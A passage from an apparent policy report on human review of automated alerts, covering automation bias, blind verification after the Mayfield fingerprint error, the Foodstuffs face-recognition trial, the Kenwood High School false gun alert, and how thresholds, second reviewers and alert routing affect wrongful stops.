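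Forcing had almost no effect on accuracy across all questions, because it also made people less likely to follow good advice. The published averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw its advice at once, and about 67% with forcing. If following the AI counts as accepting an alert, a rough calculation from the averages shows sensitivity (d′) rising from about 0.2 to 0.5 and the criterion moving towards rejection. So forcing seems to have made people somewhat better at telling good advice from bad, as well as more cautious. For reviewers of alerts, that improvement matters more than the nearly unchanged overall accuracy, because a wrongly accepted alert may lead to someone being stopped at gunpoint.

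*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a preregistered experiment, varied how AI advice was broken into parts. The advice was right 75% of the time. The variations changed how often people agreed with the advice, but not how well they told correct advice from flawed. When people overruled the AI, they were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. A drop in approvals after a redesign is therefore weak evidence that reviewers have got better at their job.

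When the AI was wrong, people in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues did best with the designs they liked and trusted least and found most difficult. But when asked if they would like to use the system often, they rated forcing designs only slightly lower on average than immediate advice (3.6 versus 3.8 on a five-point scale), and the difference was not significant. They did find the forcing designs significantly more complex.

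People who enjoy mental effort disliked forcing more than others did, but they also gained more from it on the full task, which included choosing a good replacement. Both groups improved by a similar amount at finding the ingredient, which is closer to checking an alert. An organisation that picks the design its reviewers prefer may still pick the wrong one.

### Judging first in medical imaging

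For years, some radiologists have read images first without the AI's results and then again with them. *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography* calls this the "second-reader" approach. In the "concurrent-reader" approach, the results are visible from the start.

Seeing the AI's result can heavily influence inexperienced readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers rated scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 when the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers gave that rating in 19 of 30 readings either way.

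In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists checked each of 40 X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's results at once, and eight saw them only after making a provisional diagnosis. The first group reported 71% of the findings that the AI had flagged, and the second group reported 65%. On findings where radiologists usually agree, the second group was right more often than the first when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and slightly less often when the AI was right (94% against 96%). With so few radiologists, these gaps could easily be due to chance.

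The AI flagged a finding when its confidence reached 60%, so comparing findings just below and just above that threshold shows the flag's influence more clearly. Among radiologists who saw the AI's results at once, the share reporting a finding rose from 20% just below the threshold to 48% just above it. In the judge-first group, it rose from 25% to 40%. Findings above the threshold were presumably a little easier to see, which would explain some of the rise in both groups, but the flag itself probably explains why the rise was nearly twice as large among radiologists who saw the results at once.

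The judge-first group then ignored the AI almost entirely, changing only 70 of their 10,560 first judgements, or about 5% of those that disagreed with it. This supports the objection that people defend what they have already said. It also made the experiment close to a comparison of radiologists with and without AI. Because the AI was more accurate overall than either group, the judge-first group missed chances to correct their errors by ignoring it.

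The results from German breast screening were very different. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covered 461,818 women, of whom 260,739 had at least one radiologist using the AI software. If a radiologist judged a mammogram unsuspicious but the AI classified it as highly suspicious, an alert marked the area. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, or 48%. Doctors found 204 cancers among the women concerned.

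These radiologists were far more willing to reconsider, perhaps because the software seldom prompted them to. It interrupted fewer than 1 in 100 examinations, and only when its assessment conflicted strongly with theirs. The veterinary AI's findings conflicted with a radiologist's first judgement roughly four times per X-ray. The screening radiologists were also treating real patients, which may have made them take the alerts more seriously.

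The German study doesn't prove that judging first caused the benefit. Radiologists chose when to use the software, some of the researchers work for its maker, and nobody tested a version that showed the suspicious areas from the start. The software also labelled many mammograms "normal" before anyone had read them, which is the opposite of judge-first review. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on those, compared with 30 seconds on unclassified ones.

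Another difference is that the alerts catch cancers that a person has missed, while a police reviewer mainly has to catch the machine's false alarms. If a police reviewer rejects a face match and then learns that the software gave it a very high score, a second look may turn a correct rejection into a wrongful stop. Under a safer rule, the reviewer could respond to the score by looking for other evidence, such as the person's height or whereabouts, but could not change the answer based on the same two pictures.

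Reviewers can also hold on to a first judgement that is wrong. Someone who has written "same person" may defend that answer as stubbornly as the veterinary radiologists defended theirs. Asking for a description first may be safer than asking for a verdict, because a reviewer who has written "left ear visible, no earring" has no conclusion to defend yet.

### How much time it takes

*Who Goes First?* found no detectable delay from judging first. The two groups' median times were 139 and 152 seconds per image, and their averages were 189 and 191 seconds. But the times varied so much that the experiment could have missed a substantial delay, and the judge-first group felt much more strongly that the AI had slowed them down.

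Even small delays matter when reviewers are busy. The reviewer in the previous section receives 20 plate alerts an hour and needs two and a half minutes for each. If typing the plate adds 10 seconds, the average wait before a check begins rises from about 6 minutes to about 11. With a compulsory 30-second pause, each check takes three minutes and the reviewer is busy all hour, so the queue keeps growing.

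A pause is therefore a poor choice for a busy control room, and reviewers would probably use it to work on another alert. Typing the plate is a better use of time because the reviewer has to read it anyway. At Roseville, which gets two alerts a day, neither delay would matter much.

### Should the score stay hidden?

Stewart and Kukucka suggest that face search software should hide its scores and shuffle the candidates, or reveal the scores only after the reviewer has recorded a decision. There is little evidence that this improves decisions about faces. In their own experiment, random scores changed how similar the faces seemed but not whom people picked. The case for shuffling is stronger, because fingerprint examiners in an earlier experiment favoured whichever print came first. The Dutch police are considering both measures, but Gibb and Riemen say both need more research.

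Shuffling makes examiners do more comparisons. Suppose the software puts the right print first in 95% of successful searches, a figure that Gibb and Riemen use as an example. An examiner with a ranked list of 20 usually finds the match on the first comparison, while a shuffled list takes 10 or 11 on average. The extra comparisons are also the benefit, since examiners who expect the answer at the top may skip the rest of the list. Shuffling makes most sense for a murder investigation with one important search, and least for a desk that handles hundreds a day.

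Hiding a good score also withholds useful information. In the experiment by Mueller and colleagues, people who saw the software's scores were less inclined to answer "match" than those who saw only its verdicts, and they adjusted their confidence more sensibly. On matching pairs, the correlation between the score and the change in confidence was 0.68 for people who saw scores and close to zero (−0.11) for those who saw only verdicts.

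The groups differed even in the judgements people made before seeing the software's answer for a pair, presumably because its earlier answers had influenced them. Judging first therefore protects a reviewer from the influence of the current answer but not of earlier ones. Revealing answers only at the end of a batch might help, if the alerts can wait that long.

For faces, the best compromise is probably to have reviewers record a judgement first, then show them the score, the threshold and a plain statement that the score is not a probability. A bare "match" gives reviewers the software's conclusion without showing how doubtful it was.

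A reviewer reading a plate never needs to see the machine's reading, because software can compare the two answers. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that combining independent human and AI judgements in this way is more accurate than giving people AI advice.

### Do explanations help?

Buçinca and colleagues point out that people may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, rather than use it to spot faulty reasoning. In their experiment, when the AI was wrong, people who were shown explanations right away found the right ingredient in only 8% of the questions. But the experiment had no group that saw advice without an explanation, so the advice alone may have caused most of the errors.

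*AI Knows Best?* (2025) gave tutors and members of the public AI suggestions about tutoring decisions, with or without explanations. When the AI was wrong and gave only its answer, tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the public 76%. Every form of AI suggestion led to more errors in these cases than no suggestion. Highlighting the relevant text had no notable effect on overreliance. When the AI gave written reasoning alone, tutors no longer did significantly better than the public, so a fluent argument may have offset some of the advantage of their expertise.

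An explanation is more likely to help if the reviewer can check it against the evidence. For example, an enlarged picture of a doubtful character on a license plate lets the reviewer decide whether it is a 3 or a 7. A statement that two faces are "a 93% match on facial features" only repeats the machine's conclusion in more detail.

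## Does a second reviewer help?

A second reviewer can catch false alerts that the first lets through, but helps much less if they tend to go along with the first reviewer's decision. Suppose each reviewer accepts 20% of false alerts. If the two judge independently and both must approve, only 20% of 20%, or 4%, get through. But if the second reviewer sees that the first has approved a false alert and agrees four times in five, 16% get through, so the organisation is paying a second person to reduce the share from 20% to only 16%.

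Both results come from the same formula:

pair's false approval rate = first reviewer's false approval rate × share of those errors that the second reviewer also accepts

The last term is hard to guess, because a reviewer may reject 80% of all false alerts and still accept most of the ones a colleague wrongly accepted.

Requiring two approvals also causes some correct alerts to be rejected. The table uses the 190 correct and 200 false plate alerts from the start of the report and assumes that each reviewer accepts 90% of the correct ones. In the last row, the second reviewer agrees with 95% of the first reviewer's correct approvals and 80% of the false ones.

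| Arrangement | False alerts accepted | Correct alerts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 40 | 171 |
| One reviewer with a stricter criterion | 21 | 154 |
| Two independent reviewers, both must approve | 8 | 154 |
| Two independent reviewers, a third settles disagreements | 21 | 185 |
| Second reviewer sees the first approval | 32 | 162 |

The stricter reviewer rejects as many correct alerts as the independent pair but accepts 21 false ones, compared with the pair's 8. An independent second review therefore adds information as well as caution. Adding a deferential second reviewer helps less than making a single reviewer slightly stricter. A single reviewer strict enough to accept 162 correct alerts would accept about 29 false ones, three fewer than the pair with the deferential reviewer.

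### Why two people make the same mistake

The most obvious way for a second reviewer to lose independence is to see a colleague's answer. Howard and colleagues found that labels from a human swayed people as much as labels from a computer did. Rank can add to this, because an officer who countersigns a supervisor's decision has reasons to agree that are unrelated to the pictures.

Hiding the first reviewer's answer from the second helps, but it doesn't make their judgments independent if they look at the same evidence. Suppose 160 of the 200 false alerts are easy, and each reviewer accepts 5% of those. The other 40 show a close lookalike in a poor picture, and each reviewer accepts 80% of them. Either reviewer alone still accepts 40 of the 200. Even if they never confer, both accept about 26, nearly all of them hard cases. That is 13% of the false alerts, rather than the 4% expected if their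 errors were independent. Shared training can also lead both reviewers to make the same errors, if they have learned to dismiss the same kind of difference as bad lighting.

Reviewers may also take less care because they know somebody else is looking. If each therefore accepts 40% of false alerts, two independent reviewers let 16% through, which is no better than the deferential pair. San Francisco's defence of the sergeant who stopped Denise Green rested on the assumption that somebody else had checked the alert.

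### Four experts and one fingerprint

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people. Spanish police found fingerprints on a bag of detonators and asked other countries for help through Interpol. The FBI searched a database of millions of prints, and the software returned 20 candidates, including Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), one examiner decided that Mayfield had left a print on the bag, a second examiner verified the match, and a unit chief agreed.

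The FBI watched Mayfield around the clock and arrested him on 6 May as a material witness. He said the print was not his. A court then appointed an independent expert, who concluded on 19 May that it was. On the same day, after Mayfield had spent two weeks in custody, Spanish police told the FBI that the print belonged to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian.

These four experts' errors were not independent, because they had all looked at the same unusually misleading pair of prints. Daoud's print was not in the database, so the search had turned up Mayfield's, which was very similar. Ten of the points that the FBI used to identify Mayfield were later used to identify Daoud. If the errors had been independent, and each expert made such a mistake once in 1,000 comparisons, all four would make it together once in a trillion.

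The similarity was only part of the explanation. After finding those ten points, the FBI examiners began to see further details in the blurred mark because Mayfield's print had them. The upper left part of the mark didn't fit his finger at all, and they attributed this to a separate touch, perhaps by another person. The inspector general found that the evidence did not support that explanation with the certainty they needed.

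The laboratory's procedure also made disagreement unlikely. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), examiners could choose their own verifier and discuss the case with them. The laboratory verified only positive identifications, so the verifier knew what the examiner had concluded and who the examiner was. If a verifier declined to confirm a match, a supervisor could pick another verifier without documenting the refusal. In this culture, "[t]o disagree was not an expected response."

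It is unclear how much the verifier's knowledge of the first examiner's conclusion contributed to the error. Some members of an international panel of fingerprint experts convened by the FBI said this knowledge had "tainted" the verification. The inspector general found too little evidence to blame the procedure, particularly because three experienced FBI examiners and the court's expert had all made the same identification. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the court had asked its expert to review the FBI's identification, so he presumably knew what the FBI had concluded. Examiners who know the expected answer may agree because the prints would fool anyone or because each defers to the one before, and we can't tell which from their agreement alone.

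A second opinion is of little use if the organisation treats disagreement as a misunderstanding to clear up. On 13 April, more than three weeks before Mayfield's arrest, the FBI learned that the Spanish laboratory had compared his prints with the mark and reached a negative result. Two days later, without having found out why, the FBI laboratory repeated that it was "absolutely confident". It then sent an examiner to Madrid to explain the match. The inspector general concluded that the laboratory should first have asked for the Spanish laboratory's reasons and given the prints to an examiner who had not yet taken a position.

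### What blind verification changed

The FBI later introduced blind verification for some decisions, in which a second person checks the work without knowing the first answer. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, a supervisor chooses the verifier from a different team, so that they are less likely to have overheard anything about the case. The verifier gets an unmarked picture of the crime-scene print, and ordinary photographs instead of images from the search screen, which would reveal that the software had proposed a match.

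Choosing which cases to send to a second reviewer is harder. In the plate example, one reviewer approves 211 of the 390 alerts, so sending only those to a colleague saves nearly half the extra work. But the colleague then knows that the first reviewer approved every one of them. An early proposal at the FBI was to mix in decoy prints, but staff found them difficult and slow to prepare.

The laboratory settled on a less demanding method. It blind-verifies cases in which examiners reached a conclusion about only one print, whether identification, exclusion or "inconclusive", so verifiers can't assume that a colleague found a match. These cases include the single identifications that carry the highest risk of error, which also get an ordinary verification. Examiners told the inspector general that they could not guess the original conclusion.

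The FBI also changed how it handles disagreements between two examiners. They exchange notes and discuss the prints, and a dispute they can't settle goes up the chain of command. The inspector general had preferred bringing in new examiners, because one person might talk the other into agreeing. As a partial safeguard, any identification upheld after a dispute must now pass another blind verification. Examiners must also record every disagreement in the case file, where prosecutors and potentially the defence can learn of it.

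After the Mayfield error, the laboratory blind-verified 174 older identifications that rested on a single print found through a database search, and confirmed all of them. This suggests such errors are rare, but the true rate could still be as high as about 1.7%, and the reviewers shared the original examiners' training and laboratory. The examiners said they felt free to disagree and had all done so at least a few times, which is encouraging but weak evidence that the new procedure catches more errors.

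### Pairs of face matchers and double reading of mammograms

In *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* (Carragher and Hancock, 2026), people completed the same face-matching task three times, either in one session or over three weeks. Combining a person's own answers improved accuracy, and three answers helped more than two. Spreading the attempts over weeks did not improve accuracy further. Combining answers from different people helped more than combining one person's answers.

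Some mistakes are lapses that the same reviewer may correct on a second look. Others come from how a particular reviewer sees faces, and these need a different reviewer to correct them. A shift with only one reviewer could still benefit from showing that person doubtful alerts twice, with the first answer hidden the second time.

Dowsett and Burton found that pairs who worked together on each decision did better than individuals. Howard and colleagues note, however, that the pairs did no better than their stronger member, or fell short of what independent errors would predict. *Let's talk about faces* reports that only people who had initially done poorly on their own improved. Social pressure could also explain some of the benefit, so Dowsett and Burton had some people work alone with an experimenter present, according to *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*. If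 a pair is only as good as its stronger member, an organisation may do just as well by identifying that person and sending them the difficult faces.

In many European breast screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, and a third reader or a panel settles disagreements. In a 2008 review of 17 comparisons with single reading, Paul Taylor and Henry Potts found that double reading with such arbitration raised the odds of detecting a cancer by between 2% and 15% and lowered the odds of recalling a woman for more tests by 4% to 8%. Across all forms of double reading combined, both detection and recalls rose. Much of the value of a second reader therefore depends on how a programme handles disagreements.

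Two readers who work through a batch of mammograms in the same order might tire at the same point and miss the same cancers. Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues tested this in a trial of nearly 1.2 million women in England, published in 2016. For some batches, one of the two readers worked in reverse order. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when the order was reversed and 0.87% when it wasn't, so tiring at the same point was apparently not an important cause of shared errors.

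The gains from adding a second specialist are modest. Screening programmes can also learn from biopsies and later diagnoses which reader was right, while two police officers who both accept a lookalike as a match may never learn they were wrong.

### The New Zealand supermarket trial

Foodstuffs North Island, a supermarket cooperative, ran one of the few public trials in which two people had to check every face alert. It used live face recognition in 25 stores from 8 February to 7 September 2024 to spot people who had previously behaved violently or caused other serious harm. The cameras made 225,972,004 scans, including many repeat scans of the same shoppers, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Supermarket trial of FRT inquiry results announced*. The scans produced 1,742 alerts, of which 1,208 were confirmed matches.

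That is one alert for about every 130,000 scans, and one per store every three days, so overload can't explain the mistakes. About 69% of the alerts were confirmed as matches. The commissioner described the system's original threshold as a 90% likelihood that the images matched. If most of the unconfirmed alerts were false, the alerts were right much less often than that.

In Foodstuffs North Island's supermarket trial, staff approached someone after about half of the facial recognition alerts. RNZ's *Facial recognition technology reduces serious harm in supermarkets by 16%* (2024) reports that they had the wrong person in nine cases and asked the shopper to leave in two of those. O'Shea's *Foodstuffs North Island's facial recognition trial* (2024), written when Foodstuffs had acknowledged only five misidentifications, argued for comparing them with the number of approaches instead of alerts,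 because staff can hardly discover a mistake about somebody they never speak to. Nine errors in roughly 870 approaches is about 1 in 97. Staff also confirmed more than 300 matches without approaching anyone, and any errors among those could easily have stayed hidden.

The independent evaluator attributed all nine cases to human error. But if the software flagged an innocent shopper, the alert was already wrong, and the staff's error was to accept it.

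Te-Ani Solomon, one of the two shoppers whom staff told to leave, says she showed three forms of identification to the two staff members who approached her in Rotorua (RNZ, *Woman wrongly kicked out over Foodstuffs facial recognition fail*, 2024). If her account is right, they had much better evidence than a second look at the pictures would have given them, and they didn't use it. She has taken a discrimination claim to the Human Rights Review Tribunal. Foodstuffs says it has since given staff more training, but Solomon says they had training before the trial.

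Critics think the checks failed more often. Sagen, in *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, counts 117 potential failures, using figures from the commissioner's full inquiry report:

| What the inquiry found | Cases |
|---|---|
| Staff approached someone without two people verifying the match, or learned afterwards that they had the wrong person | up to 13 |
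| Notes unclear on whether the person was a match and whether staff approached them | 70 |
| Staff approached the person, but the notes did not record whether it was a match | 31 |
| Notes unclear on the status of the match and whether staff approached the person | 3 |

Sagen goes too far in later calling all 117 failures of verification, since 104 are gaps in the notes. But the gaps make the error rate very uncertain. If all 117 were wrongful approaches, which is unlikely, the rate would be about 13% of approaches instead of 1%. We can also learn little from the trial about the value of a second reviewer. Some of the mistakes in the first row may have happened because the second check never took place, and no store used just one reviewer for comparison.

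After misidentification harmed two people, Foodstuffs raised the threshold from 90% to 92.5% and improved its watchlist pictures, rules for checking alerts and staff training. Biometric Update's *New Zealand's privacy watchdog okays Foodstuffs facial recognition trial* quotes the inquiry's finding that "there were no further harmful incidents" after these changes. Since Foodstuffs made all the changes together, nobody can tell which helped. The result could also be due to chance. If the changes came halfway through the trial and had no effect, there would still be about a one in seven chance of no harmful incidents in the second half.

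The quality of the watchlist images may have mattered as much as the reviewers. Sagen notes that the commissioner identified four causes of one serious misidentification, including the failure to check for low-quality watchlist images. Two reviewers who compare a shopper with the same blurred picture are likely to make the same mistake.

The evaluator estimated that the system had prevented about 100 serious incidents, such as assaults and abuse, and thought this justified the errors. But according to the inquiry report, as quoted by Sagen, the evaluator also thought that face recognition probably makes wrongful approaches more likely, because staff approach more people.

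Foodstuffs still uses the system. The threshold is now 93%, and staff may act only if two trained people find the faces "reasonably identical", according to Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026). The procedure does not require them to judge separately. Two people must also check each new watchlist entry, including the quality of the picture. That may be the better use of a second person, because one bad entry can cause false alerts for as long as it stays on the list. Woolworths, the other big supermarket group, is now testing face recognition in two Auckland stores, according to News Wire's *Woolworths trials facial recognition in Auckland supermarkets* (2026). It has promised that a human will always be involved before staff act, which is a looser commitment than requiring two trained reviewers.

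### When one better-informed reviewer does more

A second reviewer helps most when the decision depends on a difficult visual judgement, nobody can look up the answer in time, and a mistake would be hard to undo, as with a face match that may lead to an arrest. The second reviewer should not know the first reviewer's answer, and a disagreement should stop the action until someone finds new evidence. The EU's two-person rule for biometric matches would protect people much better if authorities read the word "separately" in the rule this way.

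A second reviewer adds little when neither reviewer checks the part that is wrong. Suppose an automated plate reader produces 100 false alerts, half of them misreads and half based on outdated records. A reviewer who checks only the plate and catches 90% of the misreads lets 55 false alerts through. Adding a second, fully independent reviewer who does the same check equally well reduces this to about 50. A single reviewer who also contacts the agency that entered the record, and catches 90% of the outdated records that way, lets only 10 through.

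Having two reviewers check every alert also halves the time they can spend on each one. If they receive 40 alerts an hour and split the queue, each reviewer has three minutes per alert, enough for a full check that takes two and a half. If both must review every alert, each has only 90 seconds, which may be too little to run the database query. Both could then sign off on an alert without either having checked the record.

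In face matching, the better-informed reviewer is the one who knows something the photographs don't show. In Robert Dillon's case, the same resemblance could have fooled three more people comparing photographs, but a reviewer who took the "regular customer" remark seriously would have had good reason to stop.

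## How should alerts be filtered, routed and acted on?

Reviewers rarely decide how many alerts arrive, who else receives them or what officers do before the check is finished. Those decisions can make a correct review ineffective. In October 2025, school safety staff in Maryland rejected a false gun alert within two minutes, but 17 minutes later police arrived and pointed guns at the student.

### What a higher threshold costs

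Raising the threshold of a face recognition system removes false alerts but also some correct ones. At a threshold of 0.6, one system found 89% of the people police were looking for and wrongly flagged about 1 in 6,000 others, according to a 2023 Metropolitan Police statement quoted by Sims.

The table starts from those figures and a hypothetical million people passing the cameras, 200 of them on the watchlist. The scores of wanted people and of strangers are assumed to follow two bell curves of equal width. The threshold changes in steps of a quarter of a standard deviation, and the last column compares each row with the one above.

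| Threshold | Correct alerts | False alerts | False alerts removed per correct alert lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps lower | 192 | 1,025 | – |
| One step lower | 186 | 430 | 99 |
| As tested | 178 | 170 | 33 |
| One step higher | 167 | 63 | 10 |
| Two steps higher | 153 | 22 | 3 |
| Three steps higher | 137 | 7 | 1 |

Each step up removes fewer false alerts for each correct one lost than the step before. Where to stop depends on what a false alert leads to and how many wanted people walk past. Losing one correct alert to avoid three false ones may be worthwhile if each false alert means an arrest, but may not be if it means a short conversation. With 20 wanted people instead of 200, every step would remove ten times as many false alerts for each correct one lost.

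Real scores may not follow bell curves, and the 2023 error rate is a poor guide to current systems. At that rate, the Met would have had about 500 false alerts from the three million faces it scanned in the year to September 2025, but it had 10. A police force needs test results for its own software, such as those in the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). The laboratory recommends a threshold of 0.64 for live use, and the Home Office has adopted it. But police may set a lower threshold, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*.

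UK police briefly raised the threshold for searches of their national mugshot database. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered the change after learning in September 2024 that the software was biased. The council reversed it the following month because forces complained of fewer "investigative leads". The share of searches returning a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%, according to Techdirt's *UK Law Enforcement Pushed Hard To Maintain Access*.

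That fall doesn't show how many useful leads police lost. Out of every 100 searches, 42 stopped returning anyone. If the culprit had been on only 5 of those 42 candidate lists, the higher threshold removed five useful leads and spared investigators 37 lists made up entirely of lookalikes. If he had been on 35 of them, the forces had a much better case. The number of leads doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, because it includes lists made up entirely of lookalikes.

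Better software can reduce false alerts without losing correct ones, because the scores it gives to correct and false matches overlap less. The Home Office told DIGIT that it had bought a new algorithm with no statistically significant bias. Foodstuffs instead kept its existing system and raised its supermarkets' threshold from 90% to 92.5%.

### Duplicates and old entries

Removing duplicate alerts has a much smaller downside than raising a threshold. About 140 Los Angeles police cars have one plate reader on the roof and another inside. When both read the same wanted plate, two alerts appear on the officers' screen at once. Several cars at one scene add more duplicates.

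Duplicates also make the records less accurate. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General found 1,182 alerts for which the logged action did not match what happened, because officers from several cars had each logged the same incident. Ideally only the officers handling the stop would log the outcome.

A system could instead open one case per plate and add each new sighting to it, so that officers still learn where the car is now. A rejection should then carry over to later alerts about the same car. This is harder when the camera misreads a plate. The Roseville camera kept reading one driver's 9 as an 8, producing a match to a wanted plate every time. Blocking that plate number would also have hidden the car that police wanted. The software would need another detail, such as the make and colour, to tell the two cars apart.

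Departments can also limit what goes on the hot list. University of New Haven's *License Plate Readers* allows manual entries only for listed reasons and requires reasonable suspicion for any entry connected with a crime. The reasons are still broad, since they include vehicles whose owners or drivers are suspected of criminal activity. *Police Department Policy* requires a sergeant or someone more senior to review each case before a plate goes on the list.

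Reviewers also need to know why a plate is on the list. A draft policy from the Truckee Police Department in California, *Automated License Plate Readers (ALPRs)*, requires each entry to include the name of the person who made it, a case number and a short account of the original call. A reviewer who has doubts then knows whom to phone.

Entries should also expire. Those that Los Angeles police make by hand lapse after three days, while the county sheriff's stay until someone removes them. If a department adds ten entries a day and forgets to clear one in 20, it accumulates about 180 outdated entries a year without expiry dates. If entries lapse after three days, it has only one or two at any time.

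However, a car still wanted on the fourth day drops off the list unless someone renews the entry. Three days would be far too short for most stolen cars, so the period should depend on the reason for the entry. Renewal is useful because it makes someone ask whether police still want the car. Milwaukee police would have had to renew the entry on Amber Newell's car while they were holding the car themselves, and might have noticed the error. But people can get used to clicking "renew" without checking, as easily as they can with "confirm".

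Removing an entry from the central database doesn't immediately remove it from every patrol car's copy of the list. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department tells deputies to load the current list before they use a plate reader, to avoid stops based on old data. Truckee Police Department's draft calls for a download at least once a day, so a car that police recover in the morning could still trigger alerts that evening. A fresh database query is therefore worthwhile even when the alert is only seconds old.

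### The cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

Baltimore County's schools use Omnilert, software that searches security camera images for guns. The company's staff review what the software flags before forwarding anything to the schools. Matthews (2026) reports in *What is Omnilalert?* that this review filtered out 96% of flagged objects, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts forwarded over two years required a call to the police. At those rates, 10,000 flagged objects would lead to about 400 alerts to the schools, and fewer than four would require police. Some of the other alerts showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so not all of them were mistakes about what the camera saw.

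On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was outside Kenwood High School with friends after football practice. He had been eating Doritos. The times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025).

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sent an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a school safety facilitator from the county police reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
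| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrived, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon" |

Allen told The Baltimore Banner that police pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him. They found only the empty bag. He and three other students sued in November 2026, alleging that officers had forced all four to their knees and handcuffed them.

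The district had a procedure for reviewing alerts, although the lawsuit accuses officials of using the technology "with no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools*). The district's reviewers did well to reject the picture quickly, since Omnilert's staff had already approved it and a company spokesperson said it still looked like a gun to most people even when they knew it wasn't one. Allen, who saw the picture, said it looked like a bag of chips.

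The rejection failed to stop the response because the alert had also gone to people with no role in checking it. Under the district's procedure, its safety department decides whether to involve the police, and principals receive alerts and cancellations only "for awareness purposes", according to the statement printed in East County Times' *BCPS Omnilert Mistakens Kenwood Student's Bag of Chips for Gun*. But a principal can phone the school's police officer at any time, so an alert could reach armed officers without passing through the reviewers.

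Maryland's inspector general for education found that 15 people had received the alert, ten of them in the county police. The principal opened it from a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the picture. The cancellation came as a separate text, which someone zooming in on a phone could overlook, according to the findings reported by The Baltimore Banner. The principal noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the school grounds.

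The alert had become a report of someone with a weapon by the time it reached the precinct. The officers who responded apparently didn't know that three people had looked at the picture and seen no gun. One of the three worked with their own department, so the county police had the correct assessment while they were sending officers to the school.

The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, have staff use the Omnilert app instead of text messages, and train school executives and police twice a year. The district retrained its administrators. It also told principals to take any concerns to its safety or school directors, according to The Baltimore Banner. Training may help, but it relies on principals remembering a procedure while looking at what seems to be an armed student.

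Charles County, also in Maryland, sends its Omnilert alerts only to its security team. "Principals are not security experts," its safety director, Jason Stoddard, told The Baltimore Banner. He also reported no false positives, but that probably depends on what he counts as one, since his team sometimes contacts parents about children with toy weapons.

Telling principals about a real gun is useful because they can lock the doors. But the system could wait to tell them until a reviewer has confirmed the alert, which would have delayed the message by about two minutes at Kenwood. If no reviewer answers within a minute or so, the system could send the principal the alert marked "not yet reviewed".

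A cancellation should also change the original alert. Anyone who opened the Kenwood link at 7:17 should have seen "cancelled at 7:06" across the picture, however far they zoomed in. A screenshot wouldn't update, though, and the principal sent one to the school's officer, according to the lawsuit. Dispatchers therefore need a way to look up an alert's current status before they send anyone, and to recall officers already on their way. The inspector general warned that the schools lose control of alert notifications once police are involved, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

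### What officers may do at each stage of checking

An officer can check a plate alert while following the car, with almost no effect on an innocent driver. Under Truckee Police Department's draft, an alert alone can justify only following. Providence Police Department's *Automated License Plate Readers (ALPR)* forbids officers to restrict anyone's freedom because of an unvalidated alert. The table builds on rules like these and adds a stricter condition for drawing guns.

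| Response | What officers need first | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the car, read its plate and query the database again | The alert | The plate reading, the record or the link to this car |
| Ask the agency that made the entry to confirm the hit, and keep following | The plate, issuing state and description of the car match an active record | The record may be outdated or mistaken |
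| Ordinary stop | The agency has checked its own files, and the reason for the entry allows a stop | The driver may have nothing to do with the crime |
| High-risk stop | All of the above, and specific facts suggesting that people in the car are dangerous | Those facts may be wrong or may concern someone else |

Requiring confirmation before an ordinary stop is stricter than usual US practice, which lets officers detain the driver first. A department that finds this too strict could allow ordinary stops after the plate check and the new query, and require confirmation first only for high-risk stops.

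Even for an ordinary stop, officers need to know why the plate is listed. Under Minneapolis Police Department's *Automated License Plate Reader (ALPR)*, they judge whether the type of hit gives them a lawful basis for a stop or they need more information. If a car is listed because its owner is wanted, Providence officers should try to match the driver to the owner's description before stopping it, in case a relative has borrowed the car.

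High-risk stops need a separate justification. In the Chinaryan case, the Ninth Circuit held that suspicion of car theft alone did not justify holding people at gunpoint. The warning that a suspect may be armed often comes from the same entry as the reason for the stop. In Brookfield, both came from an entry that Milwaukee had not cleared, so once it proved outdated, the officers had no reason to stop Newell or point guns at her. A second database query would have returned the same warning. A gun that an officer can see in the car is evidence of danger even if the record is wrong, but if all the evidence of danger comes from the record, officers should reach the agency that entered it before making a high-risk stop.

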